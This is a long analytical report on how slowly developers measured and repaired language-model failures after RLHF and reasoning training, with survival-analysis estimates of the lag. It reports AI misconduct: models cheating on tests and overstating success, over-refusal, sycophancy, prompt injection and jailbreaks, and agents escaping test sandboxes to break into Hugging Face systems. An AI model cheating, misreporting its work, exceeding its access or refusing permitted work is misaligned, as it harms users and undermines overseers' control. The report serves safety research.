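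Pretraining encourages calibration because of how it penalises errors. If the model gives the right token a probability p, the penalty is −ln(p). Suppose that, in a certain kind of sentence, one word follows 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The average penalty when the model gives the first word a probability p is

−0.7 · ln(p) − 0.3 · ln(1 − p).

The penalty is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.95. It is lowest when p equals the true frequency, so overstating the model's confidence doesn't reduce it. Statisticians call a penalty with this property *proper*.

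The reward in RLHF lacks this property. As the formula for sycophancy showed, ideal RLHF multiplies each response's old probability by e^(k·r). Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and the alternative 30%, and its top answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the top answer one point higher and k is 2, that answer's probability rises to about 95%. The model still picks the same answer and is still right 70% of the time, so its confidence is now about 25 percentage points too high.

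The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows this kind of damage in a commercial model. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training (everything after pretraining, including RLHF) on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions still did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training had not made GPT-4 less knowledgeable.

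This is consistent with the medical result, because that study compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, not with GPT-4's base model. A model can be much better calibrated than its predecessor and still be less well calibrated than it was before post-training.

GPT-4's post-training combined several steps, so OpenAI's comparison can't show which one harmed calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the steps by comparing three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. The base version and the version tuned on written examples were fairly well calibrated, but the version that had also gone through direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated. This result is mathematically expected, because both earlier stages use a proper penalty and preference training does not. It also fits the finding that post-training greatly widens the lead of a model's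 preferred answer over the alternatives.

One standard correction is *temperature scaling*, which lowers a model's confidence after training. In the example above, the odds in favour of the preferred answer rose from 2.3 to 1 to about 17 to 1. Raising the new odds to the power 0.3 brings the confidence back to 70%. But the same power may not suit every question, and the correction changes only the probabilities behind an answer, so a chatbot that writes "I'm certain" will still do so.

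More recent methods use the base model as a reference because its calibration was good. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a way to correct a finished model's confidence without changing its parameters. *BaseCal* (2026) also uses the base model as its reference. Developers of commercial models could try these methods more easily than outsiders, who usually can't access the base version.

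*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model* warns that better calibration also carries a risk, because users may trust a model more, including when it is wrong.

None of these methods has been shown to restore calibration in a commercial chatbot, so the loss of calibration remains unresolved. It attracted little public attention, perhaps because users rarely see a model's probabilities and cannot easily tell that they have become less reliable.

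### Instructions planted in outside text

*Prompt injection* works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text. If a user asks it to summarise a web page that contains an instruction addressed to the model, the model may follow that instruction instead of the user's.

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples of prompt injection that worked on GPT-3. Willison (2022) named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He also linked to a very recent academic paper that had evaluated models' susceptibility, so researchers were studying the failure almost as soon as it had a name. Within days, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot ignore its task.

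Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own commands and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped that language models could separate instructions from input in the same way. OpenAI already had a model that took the two in separate fields, but instructions planted in the input still worked. In April 2023, Willison added that a true separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

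In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote on 16 September that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable defence against prompt injection. The next day he argued against relying on a second AI model to detect attacks. A chatbot that gives one bad answer in 100 may still be useful, but a detector that misses one attack in 100 may not be enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

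The leak of Bing's instructions in February 2023 brought prompt injection to a wider public. Developers still built products that read much more outside text and could act on it. By 2025, they were treating prompt injection as a risk to assess before release. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* covers the risk for a model that can operate a computer and describes reducing harm through both training and surrounding safeguards.

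OpenAI was less forthcoming when it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison complained that OpenAI had given few details of its defences at launch and had mostly referred readers to a system card from July. On 22 October, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, addressed prompt injection directly in a long Twitter post, three years after Willison named the problem.

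Later models did not always resist attacks better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were about as vulnerable to malicious attacks during agent tasks as its previous models (*Claude Fable 5* system card). That category is broader than prompt injection, but the result gives no sign that prompt injection had been solved.

### Getting around safety training

A *jailbreak* is a way to make a model do something its safety training should prevent. Users found jailbreaks within days of ChatGPT's launch. By 4 December 2022, Willison was writing about a new game of getting AI to suggest crimes.

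GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, but OpenAI acknowledged in March 2023 that jailbreaks still worked. It did not expect training alone to solve the problem, and called for safeguards around the model, such as monitoring for abuse, and for a quick way to improve the model after release.

Developers later made these outer layers part of the product. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

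Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, having concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models offered as much help. On 1 July, it restored access with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

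That response took 19 days, within the 5-to-42-day range for the middle half of late software patches in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data. But Anthropic's new system was a stopgap, because it added another layer around the model instead of removing a particular flaw, as a software patch does.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers were still finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in even the most advanced models, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, so he knows the problem well but also has a professional interest in it.

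Barton-Cooper and Gleave also explain why the public record of jailbreaks is poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave researchers concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and most of those programmes required them to keep their findings secret, even after a fix. A developer may therefore know about a jailbreak long before the first public report, or repair it without the date becoming public. This could make the recorded lags too long or too short, and outsiders can't tell which.

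### Dating the four failures

The table measures each failure's lag from both of the disputed start dates for RLHF. It dates over-refusal and calibration by the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, but earlier public reports may exist.

| Failure | Public report | Days from 27 January 2022 | Days from 28 November 2022 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 14 March 2023 | At most 411 | At most 106 | Reduced |
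| Lost calibration | 14 March 2023 | At most 411 | At most 106 | Open |
| Prompt injection | 11 September 2022 | 227 | −78 | Open |
| Jailbreaks | 4 December 2022 | 311 | 6 | Open |

The November date suits over-refusal and jailbreaks better, because both require a model that regularly refuses requests. OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT still followed harmful instructions it should refuse. Counting from the November date, both failures had gone at least 1,403 days without a lasting fix by 1 October 2026.

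Prompt injection began before November, since Goodside had demonstrated it 78 days earlier. It depends on a model following instructions, not on what human raters prefer, so it belongs with instruction tuning. Its lag is at least 1,708 days counting from InstructGPT's release as the default, or about 2,080 days counting from the first instruction-tuned models in January 2021.

The loss of calibration is harder to date. The Mistral comparison suggests that preference training caused it, but OpenAI trained its January 2022 models on highly rated outputs without PPO, and nobody in these studies measured how that affected the models' confidence. The lag is at least 1,708 days if that training caused the loss, and at least 1,403 days if only PPO did.

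## How do the lags compare, and what explains the short and the long ones?

People usually found and measured these failures within a year, and the median lag to a first report is six months. Repairs have taken much longer, and none of the nine failures has a confirmed lasting repair. The median lag to a lasting repair therefore can't be calculated yet, but it will be at least 46 months, or at least 56 using the start dates that best fit the evidence.

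### The nine failures side by side

The table counts months from the start date that best suits each failure. For over-refusal and jailbreaks, that is 28 November 2022. Lost calibration could have begun on either RLHF date, so the table uses the later one, which makes the minimum lag shorter. For Sydney, the table counts from January 2022, although Sydney may have had no RLHF.

The sign ≤ means the step happened in that month or earlier, and ≥ means the failure was still open when the record ended. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, calls such times left-censored and right-censored. A dash marks a step that has no firm date or that no developer or researcher is known to have taken.

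| Failure | Start date | First report | First measurement | Stopgap | Routine testing | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 11 June 2020 | ≤3 | 3 | ≤10 | 18 | Unconfirmed |
| Memorised text | 11 June 2020 | 6 | 6 | – | – | Open, ≥66 |
| Sycophancy | 27 January 2022 | 11 | 11 | 39 | 42 | Open, ≥56 |
| Length gaming | 27 January 2022 | 10 | 21 | – | – | Open, ≥56 |
| Sydney's hostility | 27 January 2022 | 10 | – | 13 | – | Open, ≥56 |
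| Prompt injection | 27 January 2022 | 7 | 7 | ≤37 | ≤37 | Open, ≥56 |
| Over-refusal | 28 November 2022 | ≤3 | 8 | – | 19 | Open, ≥46 |
| Lost calibration | 28 November 2022 | ≤3 | ≤3 | – | – | Open, ≥46 |
| Jailbreaks | 28 November 2022 | 0 | – | ≤42 | – | Open, ≥46 |

Toxic text is the problem that comes closest to a lasting fix. The rate at which models produced it fell sharply in month 33, but developers then changed their tests, so nobody can show that the rate stayed low through two more releases.

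The median lag to a first measurement is seven or eight months, depending on when someone first measured jailbreaks. The median includes the Sydney failure as a very long lag because Microsoft never published a rate for it.

### Estimating the median lag to repair

An ordinary median needs a final lag for every failure. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, can also use cases that are still open. It estimates S(t), the share of failures still unrepaired t months after the start date:

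S(t) = Π(1 − repaired/at risk).

The symbol Π means multiplying together one factor for each month up to t in which a repair took place. "At risk" is the number of failures still open and under observation just before that month. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains that this number falls when a case has the event (here, a repair) or is censored. The median is the first month in which S(t) is 0.5 or lower.

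Suppose developers repair three of five failures, in months 10, 30 and 40. The other two are still open when their records end, in months 20 and 50.

- Month 10: one of five is repaired, so S = 1 × 4/5 = 0.80.
- Month 20: one record ends. S doesn't change, but only three failures are still at risk.
- Month 30: one of three is repaired, so S = 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53.
- Month 40: one of two is repaired, so S = 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27.

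The median is therefore 40 months. Someone who dropped the two open failures would get 30.

The method gives a median only if enough cases have the event. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues analyse, 81% of patients given radiotherapy alone relapsed, as did 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. The median time to relapse was 232 days for the first group and 402 days for the second.

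None of the language-model failures has a confirmed repair, so S(t) stays at 1 and has no median. The minimum lags still give a lower bound on the median. Toxic text is known to have been unrepaired only until month 33, and the nine minimums are 33, 46, 46, 46, 56, 56, 56, 56 and 66 months. The middle value is 56, so the median would be at least 56 months even if developers had repaired every open failure the day after the count. Counting all seven later failures from November 2022 lowers the bound to 46 months.

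A looser definition could count a failure as repaired once a developer either reports that a new release has at least halved the failure's rate or score on any test, or withdraws the product that showed it. Four failures meet this definition.

| Month | Repair under the looser definition | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Over-refusal: Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refuses 1.7% of XSTest prompts, against 8.3% for Claude 3 Opus | 1 × 8/9 = 0.89 |
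| 30 | Sydney: Microsoft removes Creative Mode | 0.89 × 7/8 = 0.78 |
| 33 | Toxic text: GPT-4's rate is 0.73%, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5 | 0.78 × 6/7 = 0.67 |
| 42 | Sycophancy: GPT-5's fast model scores 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o | 0.67 × 5/6 = 0.56 |

S(t) stops at 0.56, above the 0.5 needed to give a median. Sydney is the weakest of the four cases. In July 2024, a business customer reported in *Conversation Styles Missing* (BrittneyRobertson, 2024) that the choice of styles, including Creative, had disappeared from Copilot. A reply quoted Microsoft's support staff as saying that the company wanted to spare users the effort of choosing a model. If the same reason applied to the public version, Microsoft removed the last way to reach Sydney without intending to fix anything.

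A generous reader could also count lost calibration as repaired. GPT-4 was still less well calibrated than its base model, but at high confidence on medical exam questions its error was far less than half of GPT-3.5's. Adding this fifth repair, dated to month 3, lowers S(t) to 0.44 in month 42, which is low enough to give a median.

| Definition of repair | Best-fitting start dates | Seven later failures from November 2022 |
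|---|---|---|
| Strict | No median, at least 56 months | No median, at least 46 months |
| Looser | No median, at least 46 months | No median, at least 46 months |
| Looser, with calibration | 42 months | 33 months |

The dispute over the start date therefore changes the result by at most ten months. The definition of repair matters more because it determines whether a median exists. The shortest lag under any combination of start date and definition is nearly three years.

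### How far nine cases can be trusted

With only nine failures, one doubtful repair can decide whether there is a median lag, because a median requires at least five repairs. If each failure had an even chance of a loose repair within 46 months, four repairs and five repairs would be equally likely, at about 25% each.

The cases are also less independent than the method assumes. Sycophancy and length gaming both depend on raters' preferences, so a better way of collecting ratings might reduce both. The method also assumes that a case whose record ends is as likely to be repaired later as one that stays under observation (uninformative censoring). Toxic text probably violates this assumption. Its rate had fallen to 0.73%, so developers may have dropped the old test because there was little left to measure.

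Hindsight is a more serious problem because it biases the sample towards long lags. Sycophancy and jailbreaks are well known in 2026 partly because they lasted. A failure that a developer fixed within a month would have attracted few papers and been easy to overlook.

Failures that developers prevented before release leave even less of a record. InstructGPT's alignment tax is a partial exception, because OpenAI published the loss in test scores and the change in training that recovered much of it. It is unknown how many other faults developers have caught and never mentioned. The 56-month figure covers only failures that lasted long enough to become known, so the typical lag for all failures could be much shorter.

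### Five possible explanations

Quick stopgaps came partly because the problem was visible and there was something easy to turn on or off. Rewards and adversaries better explain why repairs are missing. No explanation fits every case.

Developers may act fastest on failures that users can see. Microsoft capped conversations with Sydney ten days after the launch. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a similar case on a smaller scale from February 2024. A user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Microsoft's Copilot to avoid emojis because they caused extreme pain. Copilot kept adding them and told the user that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Microsoft investigated reports like this one and strengthened its filters. Lost calibration is also consistent with this pattern, since users rarely see a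 model's probabilities and the problem is still unsolved.

Visibility seems to speed up the response mainly when a single example is enough to show the problem. One screenshot was enough to show that something was wrong with Sydney. Length gaming took longer to address, even though anyone can see that an answer is long and OpenAI mentioned the problem on the day it launched ChatGPT. A long answer looks harmless by itself, and the padding becomes obvious only beside a shorter answer that is just as good.

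A failure may also last because it improves the developer's own metrics. The clearest case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained on users' thumbs-up ratings and then tested partly by those ratings. Over-refusal is the opposite case, because needless refusals annoy paying customers and fixing them improves commercial metrics. Anthropic's over-refusal rates fell sharply. In 2022 OpenAI described such overlaps between safety and usefulness as encouraging but warned that they would not always occur.

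Long lags can't be caused only by developers rewarding the harmful behaviour. Reciting memorised text has the longest confirmed minimum lag of the nine failures, yet no developer scores a model on its ability to recite details such as phone numbers.

The third possibility is that a company can contain the failure by changing the product, without retraining the model. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and Microsoft could cap the length of Bing's conversations. Such a change doesn't always work, since AI Dungeon's model kept producing unsafe text after Latitude added its filter.

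Switches that make a product less useful also tend not to stay on. Within days, according to Neowin's *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits, with major improvements coming Thursday*, Microsoft raised Bing's limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and said it was working to bring back longer chats. A stopgap may even delay a repair by removing the bad publicity that made the failure urgent. Sydney's history is consistent with that, though one case can't establish it.

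Having a test ready before deployment should also help, and the record on toxic text supports this. *RealToxicityPrompts* appeared three months after GPT-3 went on sale but two and a half years before GPT-4, so OpenAI could compare successive models on the same prompts and report a large fall in toxic output.

Researchers had published a test for sycophancy 28 months before the April 2025 update, but OpenAI did not use one in its release checks. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

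In OpenAI's defence, an existing test may not measure the behaviour that matters. In 2022 OpenAI complained that academic tests often used multiple-choice questions and prompts unlike those of real users. This criticism applies to the first sycophancy test, which was multiple-choice and might have missed the way the updated GPT-4o encouraged people's doubts and anger. It applies less to the later test by Sharma and colleagues, in which models gave written feedback on users' own work. That test was 18 months old when OpenAI released the update.

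Finally, some lags may be long because attackers adapt to each fix. This explanation fits jailbreaks and prompt injection well, and both are still unsolved. It doesn't fit lost calibration, which is also unsolved even though nobody is attacking chatbots' confidence.

Toxic text offers a better comparison, because it occurs both with and without an adversary. Toxic replies to ordinary prompts have become rare, but toxic text has been harder to stop when instructions encourage it, as with Grok in 2025. An adversary therefore seems to make the same failure harder to fix.

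Developers can also blame an adversary too readily. Microsoft blamed crafted prompts for Copilot's disturbing replies in February 2024, but Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had received one of them, told Davalos and Bass that he had done nothing sneaky. If his account is complete, Copilot failed without an attacker. He had asked whether he should "end it all", and Copilot first encouraged him to live, then suggested he might have nothing to live for.

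### Do some failures appear only in use?

OpenAI has long argued that it must release models to learn how they fail. It calls this *iterative deployment*, which Madry (2023) described in OpenAI's statement to a US Senate forum as the careful deployment of successively more powerful systems. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* presents that model's release as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment.

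OpenAI's later post *How we think about safety and alignment* connects the policy to a view of how AI develops. If one system were going to change the world suddenly, the company would have to treat every earlier model with exaggerated caution, as it did when it withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The post adds that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive". On that view, each new training method needs its own period of real use.

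There is good evidence that use reveals things developers did not expect. OpenAI prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, then found them using it to promote dubious medical products. In the first week of Bing's chatbot, Microsoft found people using it for social entertainment, which the company had not fully envisioned. By 2025, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. A laboratory test for flattery would have seemed less urgent before people relied on the model for such advice.

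However, there were warnings before the release of both Sydney and the April 2025 update. Gupta complained about Sydney 76 days before Bing's launch. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies that dated back to November. If the report is right, some people at Microsoft knew of the fault and failed to fix it, which seems to conflict with Parakhin's later statement that nobody had complained. OpenAI had also reportedly told Microsoft to go slow.

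With GPT-4o, the warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them based on automated tests and A/B results, and Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake of the episode. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It estimated that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release, and pointed out that odd models are common and that relying on a tester's impression feels risky.

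A hypothetical example shows why both have a point. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. They would then be uneasy about 8 faulty updates and 27 sound ones, so only 23% of the updates that worried them would be faulty. OpenAI could reasonably doubt such a signal. But a 23% chance of a serious fault in a product with 500 million weekly users would easily justify a few more days of testing. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise false alarms, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

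An opinion piece in The Hill goes further, calling gradual iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure" and comparing OpenAI to a drug company that keeps selling a medicine with known faults so that people can get used to it. This overstates the case, because OpenAI did change its filters and policies after seeing how customers misused GPT-3. Still, releasing a model does not by itself repair its failures. Five of the nine failures were publicly reported within six months, but years later none has a confirmed repair.

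Repeated release can also cause new failures. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when users select good outputs from a deployed model and the developer trains the next model on them. Over several rounds, the models became much better at planning tasks and found far longer plans than the first model could. The researchers showed mathematically that this cycle amounts to reinforcement learning, with users' selections as the reward. Because nobody writes down or checks that reward, it could favour traits the developer never intended. The experiments concerned planning, where a longer valid plan is a real improvement, but in ordinary conversation users might select flattery. OpenAI said in 2023 that it trained ChatGPT further on people's conversations with it.

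Developers seem to have needed public release to find only some of these failures. Researchers had predicted toxic text, memorised text, sycophancy and length gaming before their start dates. OpenAI had noticed over-refusal and lost calibration by the time it released GPT-4, and a user in the India test reported Sydney. Only prompt injection and jailbreaks were found mainly by people experimenting with released products, and both involve an adversary's ingenuity, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

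That count makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out their false alarms. For example, OpenAI capped GPT-3's output length to guard against a misuse that proved less important than expected. Developers have limited time before release to test for a long list of possible failures, and real use helps show which ones matter.

Developers can learn from real use before a public launch. OpenAI started GPT-3 and InstructGPT as private betas and tried out risky uses with a few customers at a time. Microsoft's limited trial in India uncovered Sydney's hostility. The developer still has to collect the findings from such a trial and be willing to delay the launch because of them.

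## What baseline do these cases give for reasoning models and agents?

By early December 2026, reasoning models were nearly 27 months old, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. RLHF reached that age in late April 2024 if counted from InstructGPT, or in late February 2025 if counted from ChatGPT. In both cases, researchers had by then measured most of the known failures, but developers had not permanently fixed any of them. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, so fixing failures as slowly as in the earlier shifts may no longer be good enough.

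### RLHF at 27 months

By late April 2024, users or developers had publicly reported all seven failures that came with instruction-following models, and researchers had measured five of them. Only Sydney's hostility had a stopgap with a firm date, and no developer had begun routine testing for any of the seven. By late February 2025, developers also had safeguards against prompt injection and were publishing test results for prompt injection and over-refusal.

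Both dates fall before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. Someone who judged RLHF at 27 months would have known that sycophancy existed and how to measure it, but would not yet have seen its most public episode. The worst failures of reasoning models may also be still to come.

### Cheating on tasks and tests

A model *cheats* when it earns a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. This behavior was predictable because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) includes among its early examples a program that steered a boat in circles to collect rewards instead of finishing the race.

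OpenAI reported a case when it released o1-preview, so there was no lag before the first report. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* describes a hacking competition in which the model had to find hidden text. A mistake in the test's setup gave the model more access than OpenAI intended, which it used to get the text without solving the puzzle. OpenAI considered this harmless, but noted that the model had looked for other resources when the intended route failed.

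METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published cheating rates in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* on 5 June 2025, 266 days after the start date. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks and in over 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, possibly because it could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Other researchers published results on single games that year, so the lag was at most 266 days.

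Misunderstanding what the user wants explains little of this cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. It did so in 16 of 20 runs when asked not to cheat, and in 19 of 20 when asked to use only the intended methods. With 20 runs for each wording, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the instructions clearly did not solve the problem.

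Reasoning training seems to be a cause of specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model and the same model after further reinforcement learning for reasoning. They built eight settings where a model could score well by doing something wrong. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

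In all four pairs, the second model cheated more often than the first, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other reasoning models' output. On coding tasks, the average increase was 301%, which would raise a 10% cheating rate to about 40%. On other tasks, it was 43%. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the first models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to cheat at all. Still, the link between cheating and this training shift is better supported than the link between sycophancy and RLHF.

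Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that naming the specific thing a model must not exploit, or letting it give up, substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. That result is more encouraging than METR's, perhaps because a general request not to cheat leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating.

By June 2026, cheating was also making test results unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

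| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 95% confidence interval for the middle figure ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The failure also affects users. Rogero cites an August 2026 study by the research group Transluce, which found that in nearly 2% of real coding sessions, agents overstated their success or weakened checks on their work in ways that were flagrant or had serious consequences. Rogero works for MIRI, an institute that has long warned about the dangers of AI, but the review also reports evidence that more capable models sometimes cheat less. It found no fix that keeps working as models improve.

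### Unauthorised action on real systems

The Hugging Face break-in grew out of AI agents cheating on an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, with many of the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to block and looked for solutions on other companies' systems.

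OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents on an unauthorised message board that week at about 1,200. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it.

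The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | −14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a damaged internal service offline | −6 |
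| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests | −4 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins to contain them | 9 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 |

OpenAI began containment nine days after the break-in, about as quickly as Microsoft capped Bing's conversations after launch. That was 55 days after the first known warning, compared with 86 days for Microsoft. As at Microsoft, the warning did not reach the right people. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did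 not act on.

The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June.

Hugging Face's disclosure came 672 days after o1-preview, and OpenAI's containment came after 676. The first figure is a maximum, because other companies had similar incidents. The Decoder reported that METR had recorded dozens of these incidents across the major developers, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

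OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These pauses were stopgaps because stopping an agent doesn't change how it will behave once restarted.

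### The two shifts side by side

The table uses the same steps as before. The RLHF columns show how many of the seven failures had reached each step with a firm date. The other two columns give the month each step occurred, or a dash if the step has no firm date.

| Step | RLHF, April 2024 | RLHF, February 2025 | Cheating | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 7 | 7 | 0 | ≤22 |
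| First measurement | 5 | 5 | ≤8 | – |
| Stopgap | 1 | 2 | – | 22 |
| Routine testing | 0 | 2 | ≤15 | – |
| Lasting repair | 0 | 0 | Open | Open |

Cheating took about as long to measure as the typical earlier failure. Routine testing may have come sooner, since Anthropic measured cheating in its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models in 2025. Dating routine testing to 2025 is generous, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues complain that Anthropic gave few details and did not release the tests. One early date at one developer is weak evidence that the whole process has become faster.

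### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Outside evaluators now get more access to models, and get it earlier. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested o1 before its full release and published the results in December 2024, three months into the shift (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names a risk report as the main achievement of the spring. For that report, METR examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the companies' own agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. METR published the risk report on 19 May 2026, 53 days before the break-in.

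The warning was accurate but did not prevent the break-in. Outside evaluators can shorten the time to a first measurement, but they can't make a developer stop a test. Their independence also has limits. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block some conclusions. OpenAI did not use that right to change any conclusion, but METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

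Developers also publish more about their models than they did in 2022. The o1-preview case became public because OpenAI reported it. But system cards have gaps. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether developers tested models both with and without their safety measures. OpenAI had reported both for o1, while most companies reported only one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for its reasoning model, R1.

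The Hugging Face case shows why both tests matter. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Testing only the finished product would have made the model look far safer than it was in OpenAI's own laboratory.

Unlike earlier chatbots, reasoning models also give their overseers a written record of their working. In 2025, METR built an automatic classifier to look for cheating in this text, and OpenAI ran it on part of a set of 2,752 earlier queries to o3. METR read the highest-scoring cases and confirmed that the classifier had found real plans to cheat. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running them on those tests. Similarly, nobody was running the published sycophancy tests on GPT-4o before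 April 2025.

### Reasons to expect a longer lag

Models now replace one another quickly, so a developer that finds a fault in one model is often already training the next. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it ranked second of the 71 models that the research organisation Epoch AI was tracking. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page later placed it 151st of 247, though that rank partly depends on how many models Epoch AI chooses to track.

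Under this count, a repair must hold through two further main releases, so developers that release models more often can confirm it sooner. However, each release may get less testing.

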